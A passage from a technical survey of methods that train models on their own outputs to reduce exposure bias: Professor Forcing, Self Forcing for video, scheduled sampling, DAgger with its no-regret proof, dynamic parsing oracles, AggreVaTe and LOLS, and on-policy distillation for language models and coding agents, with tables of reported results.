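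Professor Forcing avoids Huszár's objection. It never trains the model to predict a reference word after a prefix that the word does not fit, and a perfect model would satisfy both parts of its objective. Such a model's outputs would have the same distribution as the data, so its internal states would have the same distribution whether it was reading the data or its own outputs.

The measured gains were modest. When models predicted a standard collection of news text character by character, the loss fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character. Predicting whole words showed no difference, possibly because long-range dependencies matter less when each step covers a word. Training took three times as long. Lamb and colleagues also used the discriminator's gradient only when it was right more than 75% of the time, and stopped training it when its accuracy passed 99%.

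### Video models that train on whole outputs

Researchers have revived the idea for video models, in a form closer to Professor Forcing than to scheduled sampling. Many video models are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in several steps. An autoregressive version generates a few frames at a time from earlier frames. If it is trained only on real earlier frames, small errors build up when it generates from its own, and colours often become increasingly saturated.

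*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate a complete video from its own frames during training. The loss compares the distribution of these videos with that of real ones, so no individual frame has a fixed target. The paper tests three such losses, including a reverse KL divergence, estimated with a pretrained video model, and an adversarial loss. Huszár had proposed reverse KL and adversarial training as alternatives ten years earlier.

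To isolate the effect of the prefixes, Huang and colleagues kept the reverse KL loss and changed only how the model produced its training videos. The scores come from VBench, an automatic test of how good the videos are and how well they match the prompt.

| Earlier frames during training | Several frames at a time | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real, with added noise | 82.76 | 80.56 |
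| The model's own | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Generating one frame at a time gives errors more steps to build up. It lowered the scores of the models trained on real frames by 2 to 4 points but barely changed the score of the model trained on its own frames. This is better evidence of exposure bias than most work on scheduled sampling provides, because the training loss has the same form in every row. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because replacing real earlier frames with the model's own also corrects what the loss measures. With real earlier frames, the loss is computed on videos that the model would never produce by itself.

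Training took little compute because Huang and colleagues began with a pretrained model of 1.3 billion parameters and used only four denoising steps per frame. A run with the reverse KL loss took about an hour and a half on 64 H100 processors. Each step of a video rollout also produces many pixels in parallel, whereas a language model's rollout needs a separate step for every token.

To save memory, Self Forcing blocks the gradient between frames. This brings back the problem of the cat and the dog, because training cannot use a bad late frame to correct the early frame that caused it. *Connected Self Forcing* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) restores part of this gradient by recomputing selected steps, and reports better quality and consistency in videos of 60 and 240 seconds. Huang and colleagues found that the quality of Self Forcing's output still declined in videos much longer than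 those in training. The mismatch between training and generation may not explain all of this decline, since *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that blurring and colour shifts persist after training has removed the mismatch.

### Speech and physical simulation

Scheduled sampling is still used mainly where the target stays correct after the model makes a mistake. *SMORE* (2026) uses it to simulate systems governed by physical equations. *Bridging the gap between training and inference in LM-based TTS models* (2025) gradually switches a text-to-speech model from true sound tokens to its own. *GenTSE* (2025), which extracts one speaker's voice from a mixture, takes the replacement tokens from a frozen copy of the model so that they stay stable while the model learns.

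Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, studied a language model that transcribes a talk one utterance at a time, using its transcripts of earlier utterances as context. An error in the context does not change what the speaker says next, so the target remains correct. In training, they replaced the correct context with transcripts from another recogniser, Whisper, and hid the context half the time. With two earlier utterances as context, the word error rate fell only from 5.59% to 5.47% on TED talks and rose slightly on audiobooks, from 7.13% to 7.32%. When they never hid the context, Whisper's transcripts raised the error rate on TED talks from 6.89% to 8.15%.

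Guo and colleagues got a larger improvement from a further stage of training, in which they collected the model's own bad transcripts and trained it to prefer the correct ones. This reduced the error rate on TED talks to 5.17%. Whisper's mistakes may be a poor substitute for the model's own, but this stage also changed the training objective, so the comparison does not show which change made the difference.

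### Large language models

No large general-purpose language model is publicly known to have used token-by-token scheduled sampling. The nearest examples are smaller or more specialised. *Reason2Decide* (2025) applies the schedule to whole answers. It trains a version of Google's T5 language model to explain medical decisions, giving it the correct decision at first and its own prediction later.

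The results above give developers little reason to try scheduled sampling in pretraining. Even the fast version lowers training speed by about a quarter, and its gains are inconsistent in the larger models tested. The next word in open-ended text is also uncertain, and this kind of uncertainty makes the training target wrong. Huang and colleagues recommend parallel training on existing data first, followed by a shorter stage in which the model generates its own sequences. They observe that language models are already moving in this direction through reinforcement learning.

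## DAgger: expert answers on the states the learner reaches

Scheduled sampling lets a model depart from the reference text but keeps the reference as its target. In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, an expert provides a new target that fits what the model has produced. Ross and colleagues designed it mainly for steering and game playing, where the expert can be a person with a joystick or a program that plans ahead. Either can usually find a sensible action in a position that a good player would never have reached.

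### The algorithm

The training set D starts empty. Each round i then has five steps:

1. Form an acting policy that takes the expert's action with probability βᵢ at each step and the learner's action otherwise: πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ.
2. Run this policy for T steps, once or several times, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, whoever was in control at the time.
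4. Add these pairs of state and answer to D, which still holds the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next learner, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.

After the last round, the developer keeps the learner that does best in a validation test.

The expert mixing rate β usually starts at 1, which makes the first round ordinary behaviour cloning. The expert labels every state regardless of β, which only determines who is in control. If a poor early learner is always in control, it wastes the expert's time by visiting many states that no later learner will reach. If the expert stays in control for too long, the data again cover only the states the expert visits. Ross and colleagues allow any schedule in which the average of β over all rounds goes to zero. In the simplest schedule, the expert acts only in the first round.

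Keeping the data from earlier rounds stops the learner from switching back and forth between opposite errors. Suppose a kart drifts off the left of the track, and the expert's answers teach it to steer right. A learner trained on those answers alone might drift off the right in the next round, and the round after that would undo the correction. A learner trained on the data from all rounds has to correct drift in both directions. Each new round also makes up a smaller share of the data, so successive learners tend to differ less.

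### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, the driving game in which a kart trained by plain imitation fell off the track several times a lap however much data it had. They used a linear controller that steered five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen, and collected one lap, or about 1,000 decisions, per round. The expert drove only in the first round. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. With SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from all rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Plain imitation used the same kind of controller, so DAgger's improvement over it must come from the states that the expert labelled.

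In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the image. Learners trained only on the planner's recordings often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before it reached one, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's learners got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states with the actions it would take, and later learners escaped.

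On stages about 4,250 units long, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units with DAgger when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when β halved every round. Ross and colleagues suggest that an occasional expert action frees Mario when he is stuck, so the data repeats one position less often and is more varied. This is plausible, but the difference is only about 1% of a stage, and halving was the best of nine rates they tried. When β fell by only 10% each round, the learner was still improving when training ended after 20 rounds.

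The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time. A linear classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of them right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised accuracy to 83.6% when the classifier trained on correct previous letters, and to 85.5% when it trained with DAgger. As in other labelling tasks, scheduled sampling would have had the right target here. A version of SEARN that discarded its old policy every round did about as well as DAgger here, although it was unstable in Mario. Ross and colleagues point out that the previous letter is only a small part of the input, so changing the policy changes the data very little.

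### Why low regret gives a good policy

Every new learner reaches new states, so the process does not obviously end with a policy that does well on its own states. Ross and colleagues' proof uses an idea from online learning, the study of repeated decisions under changing conditions.

In each round, a player chooses a policy, then finds out the loss function for that round and pays the loss. The loss functions can change in any way, so nobody can guarantee a low total. A player can sometimes guarantee a low regret, which is the gap between the player's average loss and that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

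(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N

A method is called no-regret if γ_N goes to zero as the number of rounds N grows.

Suppose a player repeatedly names a number before seeing a target that alternates between 1 and 0, and the loss is the squared distance between them. The follow-the-leader strategy always picks the number that would have done best so far, which here is the average of the past targets. It soon settles near 0.5, the best fixed choice, and its average regret approaches zero. Now suppose the player must name either 0 or 1, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer. If follow the leader settles ties in favour of 0, it is wrong every time, while either fixed answer is right half the time, so its average regret stays at one half.

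DAgger is follow the leader, because it always trains the policy that fits all the data so far. Leaving β aside for now, the loss function in round i is

ℓᵢ(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the rollouts of learner i

where ℓ(s, π) is at least the probability that π disagrees with the expert in state s. The loss that learner i pays, ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ), is therefore an upper limit on its error rate on the states it reaches itself. This is the rate ε′ that behaviour cloning leaves uncontrolled.

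Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. The best of the N learners is at least as good as the average one, so

minᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

If one mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the earlier bound for a learner on its own states gives

J(best learner) ≤ J(expert) + uT(ε_N + γ_N)

With a suitable loss, γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N. After about uT rounds, uTγ_N is at most a constant, and the remaining extra cost is about uTε_N.

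Mixing in the expert's actions hardly affects this result. The expert acts at least once in a rollout with probability at most Tβᵢ, so once βᵢ is far below 1/T, the learner chooses every action in nearly all rollouts. If β halves every round and T is 1,000, β falls below 1/T in round 11. The early rounds affect the average less as N grows.

The proof so far assumes unlimited rollouts in each round. With only a few per round, Ross and colleagues' basic bound requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is a million for a 1,000-step lap even if u is 1. The kart needed 15 rounds, so the theorem is much more useful for understanding why the method works than for predicting how long training will take.

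### What the guarantee takes for granted

The bound is useful only if ε_N is small, which means that some policy available to the learner must agree with the expert in nearly all the states reached during training, including the unusual ones that early policies reached. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested how much this matters on 100 random grid worlds. With a linear classifier too simple to represent the expert, DAgger beat plain imitation, though neither matched the expert. Both methods reached the expert's level at the same rate when they used deep decision trees.

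Laskey and colleagues also proved that on some problems plain imitation converges to the best policy while DAgger may converge to a worse one. Recovering from a mistake can be harder to learn than avoiding it, and DAgger's data contain many recoveries. This result is consistent with Ross and colleagues' theorem, which only compares DAgger with the best policy for the data it collected.

For γ_N to shrink like 1/N, the loss should be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl as the parameters change. It then has a single lowest point, which one more round of data moves only slightly. The kart's controller met this condition, but deep networks do not, and *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* (2020) acknowledges this about its own model. Developers can still use DAgger with a deep network, but this theorem no longer bounds the regret.

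When the loss counts disagreements directly, without a convex substitute, the average regret may never vanish. Li and Zhang (2022) prove this in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* for some problems where the learner must choose one of its original policies each round, even at random. The learner is in a similar position to the player who had to name 0 or 1. Li and Zhang instead let it use a mixed policy, whose weights the algorithm can adjust gradually.

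The proof can do without convexity if the expert is deterministic and is one of the learner's candidate policies. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, ask the expert about only one state per rollout and train with logarithmic loss. After N answers, the learner's reward falls short of the expert's by at most about

uT log|Π| / N

where |Π| is the number of candidates. If the expert instead spends the same N answers on full demonstrations, the bound for behaviour cloning is about RT log|Π| / N, where R is the highest possible reward in a run. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when u is much smaller than R, unless an answer costs far more than a step of a demonstration. Foster and colleagues found no such advantage in the worst case because they counted whole annotated trajectories.

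In tests on four simulated robots, this method needed fewer labels than behaviour cloning, and on several it did at least as well with half as many. The experts were trained neural networks, which can label any number of states.

The expert's role in DAgger is harder for a person than for a planner. In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster. They either steered the robot themselves or watched it act and then gave the correct movement for each moment. After 60 runs, the robot succeeded 60% of the time when people had steered it and 40% when they had corrected it. People giving corrections had to imagine the effect of each one, and their corrections were often inconsistent. A planner avoids these problems, and *GN0* (2026) uses one to label the positions that a navigation agent reaches while exploring.

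### An expert on half-wrong sentences

Nobody can ask the people who wrote the training data how to finish a sentence the model has garbled. Researchers first worked around this problem in dependency parsing, where the set of possible outputs is small enough to analyze exactly.

A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In "He wrote her a letter", the heads of "He", "her" and "letter" are all "wrote". The parser in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) reads from left to right and keeps unfinished words on a stack. At each step it can move the next word onto the stack, link the next word with the top word on the stack, or remove the top word from the stack if it already has a head.

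Suppose the parser moves "her" onto the stack without linking it to "wrote", which makes that link impossible. The older kind of expert, a static oracle, follows rules that are reliable only if the parser has made no mistakes. It leaves "her" on top of "wrote", so the parser can't link "letter" or the full stop to "wrote" either, and three links are lost in total. The best continuation is to make "letter" the head of "her". This is wrong, but no more correct links are lost, because the correct link for "her" was already impossible. It also removes "her" from the stack, so the parser gets all the other links right.

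Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle finds such moves from any position. It computes the cost of an action as

cost = fewest lost links possible after the action − fewest possible before it

and accepts every action with a cost of zero. The program doesn't have to search for the best tree. In this parser, correct links that are still possible one by one are also possible together, so it only needs to count how many correct links an action rules out. Goldberg and Nivre (2013), in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, extended the method to other parsers with this property.

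From the third pass through the data, the training program followed the parser's own choice 90% of the time, even if it was wrong. Goldberg and Nivre describe this as an approximation of DAgger. The program updated the parser after each mistake and didn't store the visited states. On the standard English test set, the share of words with the right head and the right type of link rose from 87.69% to 88.72%. The average gain over ten languages was 1.5 points, but the scores for Turkish and Hungarian hardly changed.

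Another version of the parser used the same model and oracle but trained only on paths without mistakes. It scored 87.83% on the English test set, so most of the gain came from training on states that followed a mistake. Exposure bias is therefore the likely explanation for this version's lower score.

Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser*, adapted the method to a neural parser. *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (2016) reported a new problem with neural networks. After one pass over the training sentences, its parser had memorised them so well that it made too few mistakes to learn from. Training therefore sometimes followed a wrong action even when the parser had scored a right one higher. When a model has memorised its training inputs, even on-policy rollouts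 on them can miss the states it will reach on new inputs.

### Oracles for F1, BLEU and ROUGE

Yang and colleagues built oracles for other language tasks. One task was to find names in text by tagging each word as the beginning of a name (B), inside one (I) or outside any name (O). Suppose a place name starts at the current word, but the model has already tagged the previous word as the beginning of a place name. The reference tag is B, which would start a second name, but the oracle answers I, which extends the first name and earns credit for a partial match. The oracle's answers are provably optimal for an F1 score that counts partial matches.

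| Data and model | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German news, BERT | 86.55 | 86.72 | 87.02 |
| English news, BERT | 89.89 | 89.98 | 90.21 |
| English news, FLAIR | 91.50 | 92.72 | 93.08 |
| Tweets and other informal text, FLAIR | 47.52 | 48.91 | 49.40 |

DAgger did best in every row, but with the FLAIR models scheduled sampling had already achieved about three-quarters of the gain.

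BLEU and ROUGE depend on counts over the whole output, so finding the best continuation exactly would take too long. Yang and colleagues approximate it with a beam search that extends the model's prefix with words from the reference, keeps the highest-scoring extensions at each step, and returns the next word of the best one. If the reference is "so we should submit the conference paper by midnight" and the model has left out "the", the oracle continues with "conference paper by midnight".

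This produced better summaries than teacher forcing or scheduled sampling, but didn't help in translation. A Slovenian–English model that scored 11.67 BLEU after teacher forcing scored between 11.16 and 11.44 after five more passes with DAgger, and 11.28 after five more passes of teacher forcing. By that late stage of training, the oracle's continuations were barely better than the reference's. With a beam of 5, they scored 2.98 BLEU points higher after two passes of teacher forcing, but only 0.11 higher after 21. The model's prefixes had presumably become so close to the reference that copying the rest of it was nearly the best continuation.

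An oracle based on word overlap also can't recognise a good translation that uses different words from the reference. A language model used as the expert doesn't depend on such overlap. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) equates one form of distillation that uses such an expert with DAgger.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert the same. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car on a cliff road. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. A learner that can't avoid all mistakes might therefore reduce its average disagreement by driving off the cliff at once.

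Their method, AggreVaTe, records what an action costs as well as what the expert would do. The learner runs until a randomly chosen step and takes an exploratory action there. The expert then takes over to the end, and the program records the total cost from that step on, called the cost-to-go. The next learner trains on all such records to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. With a no-regret method and enough rounds, its extra cost over the expert is at most

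T × ε_class

where ε_class is the average extra cost-to-go per decision of the best available policy. The factor u is gone because the method measures the cost of each mistake directly. In return, each run yields information about only one action.

The cost-to-go is calculated as if the expert will take every later action, which can mislead a much weaker learner. Suppose the expert takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, while the learner could manage only a longer, safer one. AggreVaTe favours the short road because the expert does well on it, and the learner eventually drives off a cliff.

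Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, deal with this by sometimes letting the learner complete the output itself. Their method, LOLS, tries every possible action in each state the learner reaches, then picks either the expert or the learner at random to finish. They tested it on dependency parsing with three experts: a dynamic oracle, a weaker set of rules commonly used before dynamic oracles, and one that made arbitrary moves. The figures are the percentage of words with the right head.

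| Expert | Expert completes | Either, at random (LOLS) | Learner completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic oracle | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Weaker rules | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary moves | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The expert should make no difference in the last column, so the 0.7-point spread there is a rough estimate of the noise. Allowing for that noise, LOLS does as well as expert completions when the expert is optimal, and far better when the expert is poor. A learner that completes every run itself is doing reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues describe as a much harder problem.

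LOLS is designed to find a policy that cannot be improved by changing a single decision. Chang and colleagues prove that finding such a policy takes a number of updates exponential in T in the worst case. Like SEARN, LOLS tries every action, which was practical here because the parser had only three.

### Search histories that label themselves

Some tasks provide an expert without any search or extra runs. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the passages needed to answer a complex question. At each step, the model reads the question and the passages found so far, then retrieves another. Training histories usually contain only correct passages, but in use, 70% of histories for questions that needed four passages contained a wrong one by the third step.

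The training data list the correct passages for each question. Whatever the model has already retrieved, the correct next passage is the first one on the list that it hasn't found yet, so every state has a label without extra annotation.

Qiu and colleagues kept correct histories for half of the training states and varied the other half. They counted the questions whose correct passages were all in the top five.

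| Other half of the training states | All passages found |
|---|---|
| Correct histories | 44.6% |
| Correct histories with wrong passages inserted | 47.9% |
| The model's own histories, collected once | 48.4% |
| The model's own histories, collected again on every pass | 50.5% |

About half of the gain came from training with any wrong passages at all, much as random words produced part of scheduled sampling's gain in captioning. Most of the rest came from collecting new histories as the model changed. Unlike DAgger, this method discards the model's old histories on each pass and relies on the correct histories for stability. The table reports single runs, and the full method averaged 49.3% over five other runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

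A further test gave the teacher-forced and on-policy models the same histories. When these contained no mistakes, the models found a missing passage 67% and 69% of the time, respectively. After one wrong passage the rates were 25% and 36%, and after two or more they were 15% and 29%. Qiu and colleagues then deleted the wrong passages from the faulty histories. This raised the teacher-forced model's success rate from 20.8% to 32.1%, but the on-policy model's only from 33.1% to 35.3%, because its own mistakes had lowered its success rate much less.

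## Teacher models as the expert: on-policy distillation and agent training

Most tasks have no list of correct next steps that a program could look up, so DAgger needs an expert that can read any partial answer and show how to continue it. A stronger language model can do this by writing the next passage itself, or by giving the probability it would have assigned to each token the student wrote. On-policy distillation uses these probabilities. Computing them takes little compute because the teacher can score a whole finished answer in one forward pass.

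### How the teacher grades a token

In its most common form, one round of training has four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt, drawing each token at random from its own distribution. The program stores the probability of each token drawn.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer, and computes its own probability for each of those tokens.
3. For each token, the program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's weight.
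4. An update makes tokens with positive weights more likely after the same prefixes, and tokens with negative weights less likely.

The next round starts with new answers from the updated student. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the student doesn't have to finish an answer before training on it, because every token gets its own grade.

The weight in step 3 comes from the reverse KL divergence. Let π be the student's next-token distribution after a prefix s, and q the teacher's. The divergence is

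D(s) = Σᵥ π(v | s) [log π(v | s) − log q(v | s)]

Differentiating with respect to the student's parameters gives two sums:

∇D(s) = Σᵥ ∇π(v | s) [log π(v | s) − log q(v | s)] + Σᵥ π(v | s) ∇log π(v | s)

The second sum equals Σᵥ ∇π(v | s), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the first, ∇π can be written as π ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over tokens that the student draws:

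−∇D(s) = E[A(v) ∇log π(v | s)], where A(v) = log q(v | s) − log π(v | s)

A single sampled token therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the direction that reduces the divergence.

This derivation holds the prefix fixed. Each token also affects the prefixes that follow, and the full gradient for a whole answer would include that effect. Thinking Machines Lab leaves it out because including it brought no improvement in practice. Training therefore penalises a token that leads to mistakes later in the answer only if the teacher assigns it a low probability at that point.

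### One token with numbers

Suppose the student has written "I took a walk" and only three tokens can come next. The probabilities are invented. The last two columns show how strongly an average update pushes each token's score, which the model converts into a probability. The push is π(A + D) for reverse KL and q − π for forward KL.

| Next token | Student π | Teacher q | Weight A | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL |
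|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.500 | 0.600 | +0.18 | +0.46 | +0.10 |
| yesterday | 0.300 | 0.398 | +0.28 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| walk | 0.200 | 0.002 | −4.61 | −0.77 | −0.20 |

Both divergences discourage a second "walk", but reverse KL does so about four times as strongly. Forward KL has the stronger effect when the student gives a good option too little probability. If the teacher gave "together" a probability of 0.3 and the student gave it 0.001, forward KL would push its score up by 0.30 and reverse KL by about 0.006. The student would draw the word about once in a thousand attempts, and the sampled form of the method gives the student no direct training signal on words it doesn't draw. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning, which can teach the student new words and facts, then uses on-policy distillation.

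Computing the exact training signal requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *Muted Distillation* (2026), which trains agents, uses only the sampled token because the full comparison does not fit in memory. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that compares the models on a small set of the most probable tokens. Its estimates are less noisy than those from a single token, but they are biased because they ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

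Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about how many ice cubes remain whole in a hot frying pan. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher penalised the words that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. The teacher grades each token on how likely it is given the text before it, so even a false statement can get a good grade.

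### From ImitKD to Qwen3

*Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (Jang, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) traces on-policy distillation to ImitKD, a 2020 system inspired by imitation learning that trained a student on a mixture of fixed texts and texts the student had generated. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced GKD, which made it possible to train on the student's texts alone and to choose among several divergences. *MiniLLM*, by Gu, Dong and colleagues, applied reverse KL to whole answers. The Qwen team at Alibaba then used on-policy distillation to train its Qwen3 models in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab set out to reproduce that result.

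### What it achieved in mathematics

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts, after which it scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%, using roughly 77,000 prompts with four answers each. Extrapolating from the earlier scores, the company estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

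| Way from 60% to 70% | Extra student compute (10²⁰ operations) | Teacher compute (10²⁰ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| More supervised fine-tuning (extrapolated) | 15 | 34 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On-policy distillation took about one-ninth as much compute as fine-tuning if the teacher's example answers already existed, and about one-thirtieth if the developer had to generate them. These ratios depend on extrapolating fine-tuning's improvement, though the company calls the extrapolation optimistic for fine-tuning because that improvement might have stalled.

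The Qwen team's own report compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Starting from a similar model that scored 55.0%, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

In a more direct comparison, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the original training, and total compute fell by a factor of 50 to 100. The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which distillation can then copy. The saving therefore applies only after that search has been done.

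Distillation can also work well with very few prompts. Using 5,120 sampled answers to a single maths problem, the student came close to the teacher's AIME score. Reinforcement learning on one repeated problem often leads a model to memorise the answer, but here the student had to match the teacher's probabilities throughout thousands of different attempts.

### Restoring lost skills

Thinking Machines Lab also tested on-policy distillation as a remedy for forgetting. The lab first trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents doubled from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then trained this model further on prompts unrelated to the documents, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Its instruction-following score recovered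 to 83%, and its score on the document questions rose to 41%.

When the company used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. This is probably because any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it changes the model a little and the stored answers are no longer on-policy. On-policy distillation collects fresh answers after each update and trains the student toward a teacher that stays fixed.

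### Is exposure bias the reason?

The Thinking Machines results don't show how much of the gain came from training on the student's own prefixes, because on-policy distillation also changed the training signal. It replaced the forward KL of supervised fine-tuning with reverse KL, and it graded the student's tokens with the teacher's probabilities instead of giving the student single examples to copy.

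Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, reduced exposure bias without any student rollouts. They defined exposure bias as the student's divergence from the teacher on the student's prefixes, minus its divergence on the teacher's prefixes. They trained students on the teacher's text with a mixture of two losses, one that matched the teacher's whole distribution and one that raised the probability of the token the teacher had written. Adding the second loss increased divergence on the teacher's prefixes but reduced exposure bias by a larger amount, so divergence on the student's prefixes fell.

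The proposed explanation is that there are two kinds of position. In a derivation, changing a plus sign to a minus can ruin everything that follows, so it is better to concentrate probability on one safe token. In conversation, "great" will usually do as well as "excellent", and matching the teacher's whole distribution keeps the variety. The mixed methods outperformed on-policy baselines in reasoning and coding and cut the resources needed for training by a factor of 9.7. The students in the main tests were small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters in the pairs listed, but the result weakens the assumption that a student must generate its own outputs during training to become robust to its own mistakes, since avoiding the first mistake also helps.

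### Agents that share the work with a teacher

An agent that fixes software may take 80 turns to search files, edit code and run tests. A weak student working alone may spend most of a rollout in the wrong file, where even good advice from the teacher helps little. Li and colleagues therefore return to DAgger's original mixture of expert and learner.

As in DAgger, the teacher labels every state and acts in a shrinking share of them. Here each action is a whole turn, and the student trains on each round's new data rather than on everything collected so far. In a second version, modelled on AggreVaTe, the student acts alone for a number of turns and the teacher then finishes the task.

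Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They tested the students on 100 tasks held out from training and on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training | 4B, held-out | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-out | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
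|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| Mixed turn by turn | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

Turn-by-turn mixing did best at both student sizes. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 18 and 17 tasks. These margins are small, but their similarity at both sizes makes chance a less likely explanation. The reinforcement-learning run is a weak comparison because it used only 293 training tasks, while the others used 2,338.

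Much of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from learning to submit a solution at all. The untrained 4B student submitted one for about half of the tasks, while students trained with supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation or turn-by-turn mixing did so for about 98%. Mixing must therefore have outperformed the other two methods because its solutions were better.

The training curves fit the idea that student-only rollouts are wasteful at first. After 3,000 training samples, the mixed method solved 20% of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. With more data, the mixed method reached 26%, while supervised fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. On states the student itself reached, the fine-tuned student's divergence from the teacher fell from 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to 0.126, whereas the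 mixed method's stayed near 0.10. That difference would be expected if imitating teacher-only runs left the student unprepared for its own states.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had already let a student model start a task and an expert model finish it. The expert takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns and isn't told that another model wrote the earlier ones. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix. The method keeps only runs whose final code passes the tests, and trains the student only on the expert's turns.

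These corrections raised SWE-bench Verified scores over traditional imitation by 14% at 7 billion parameters and 13% at 32 billion. Both gains are relative, so they are much smaller in percentage points. Differences in test set-up can change scores just as much. The corrected 32B agent scored 40.0%. A published rival scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%.

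Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee. Only the expert's first turn after the switch responds to a state that the student reached alone, and later states increasingly reflect the expert's choices. But the program can check whether a correction worked when the expert completes the run, and it can't when the expert suggests only a single turn. They also found that passing the tests was not a sufficient filter for the student's own runs. Training on the successful ones could still make the student much worse, partly because some contained long loops of nearly identical actions.

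Both agent methods need only the teacher's text, so they work with closed models that don't provide token probabilities. Lauffer and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher for their larger student. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student generates, and comparing the two models' probabilities directly also requires both to split text into the same tokens. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to teachers and students from different model families, which often split text differently.

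### When the teacher reads text it would never write

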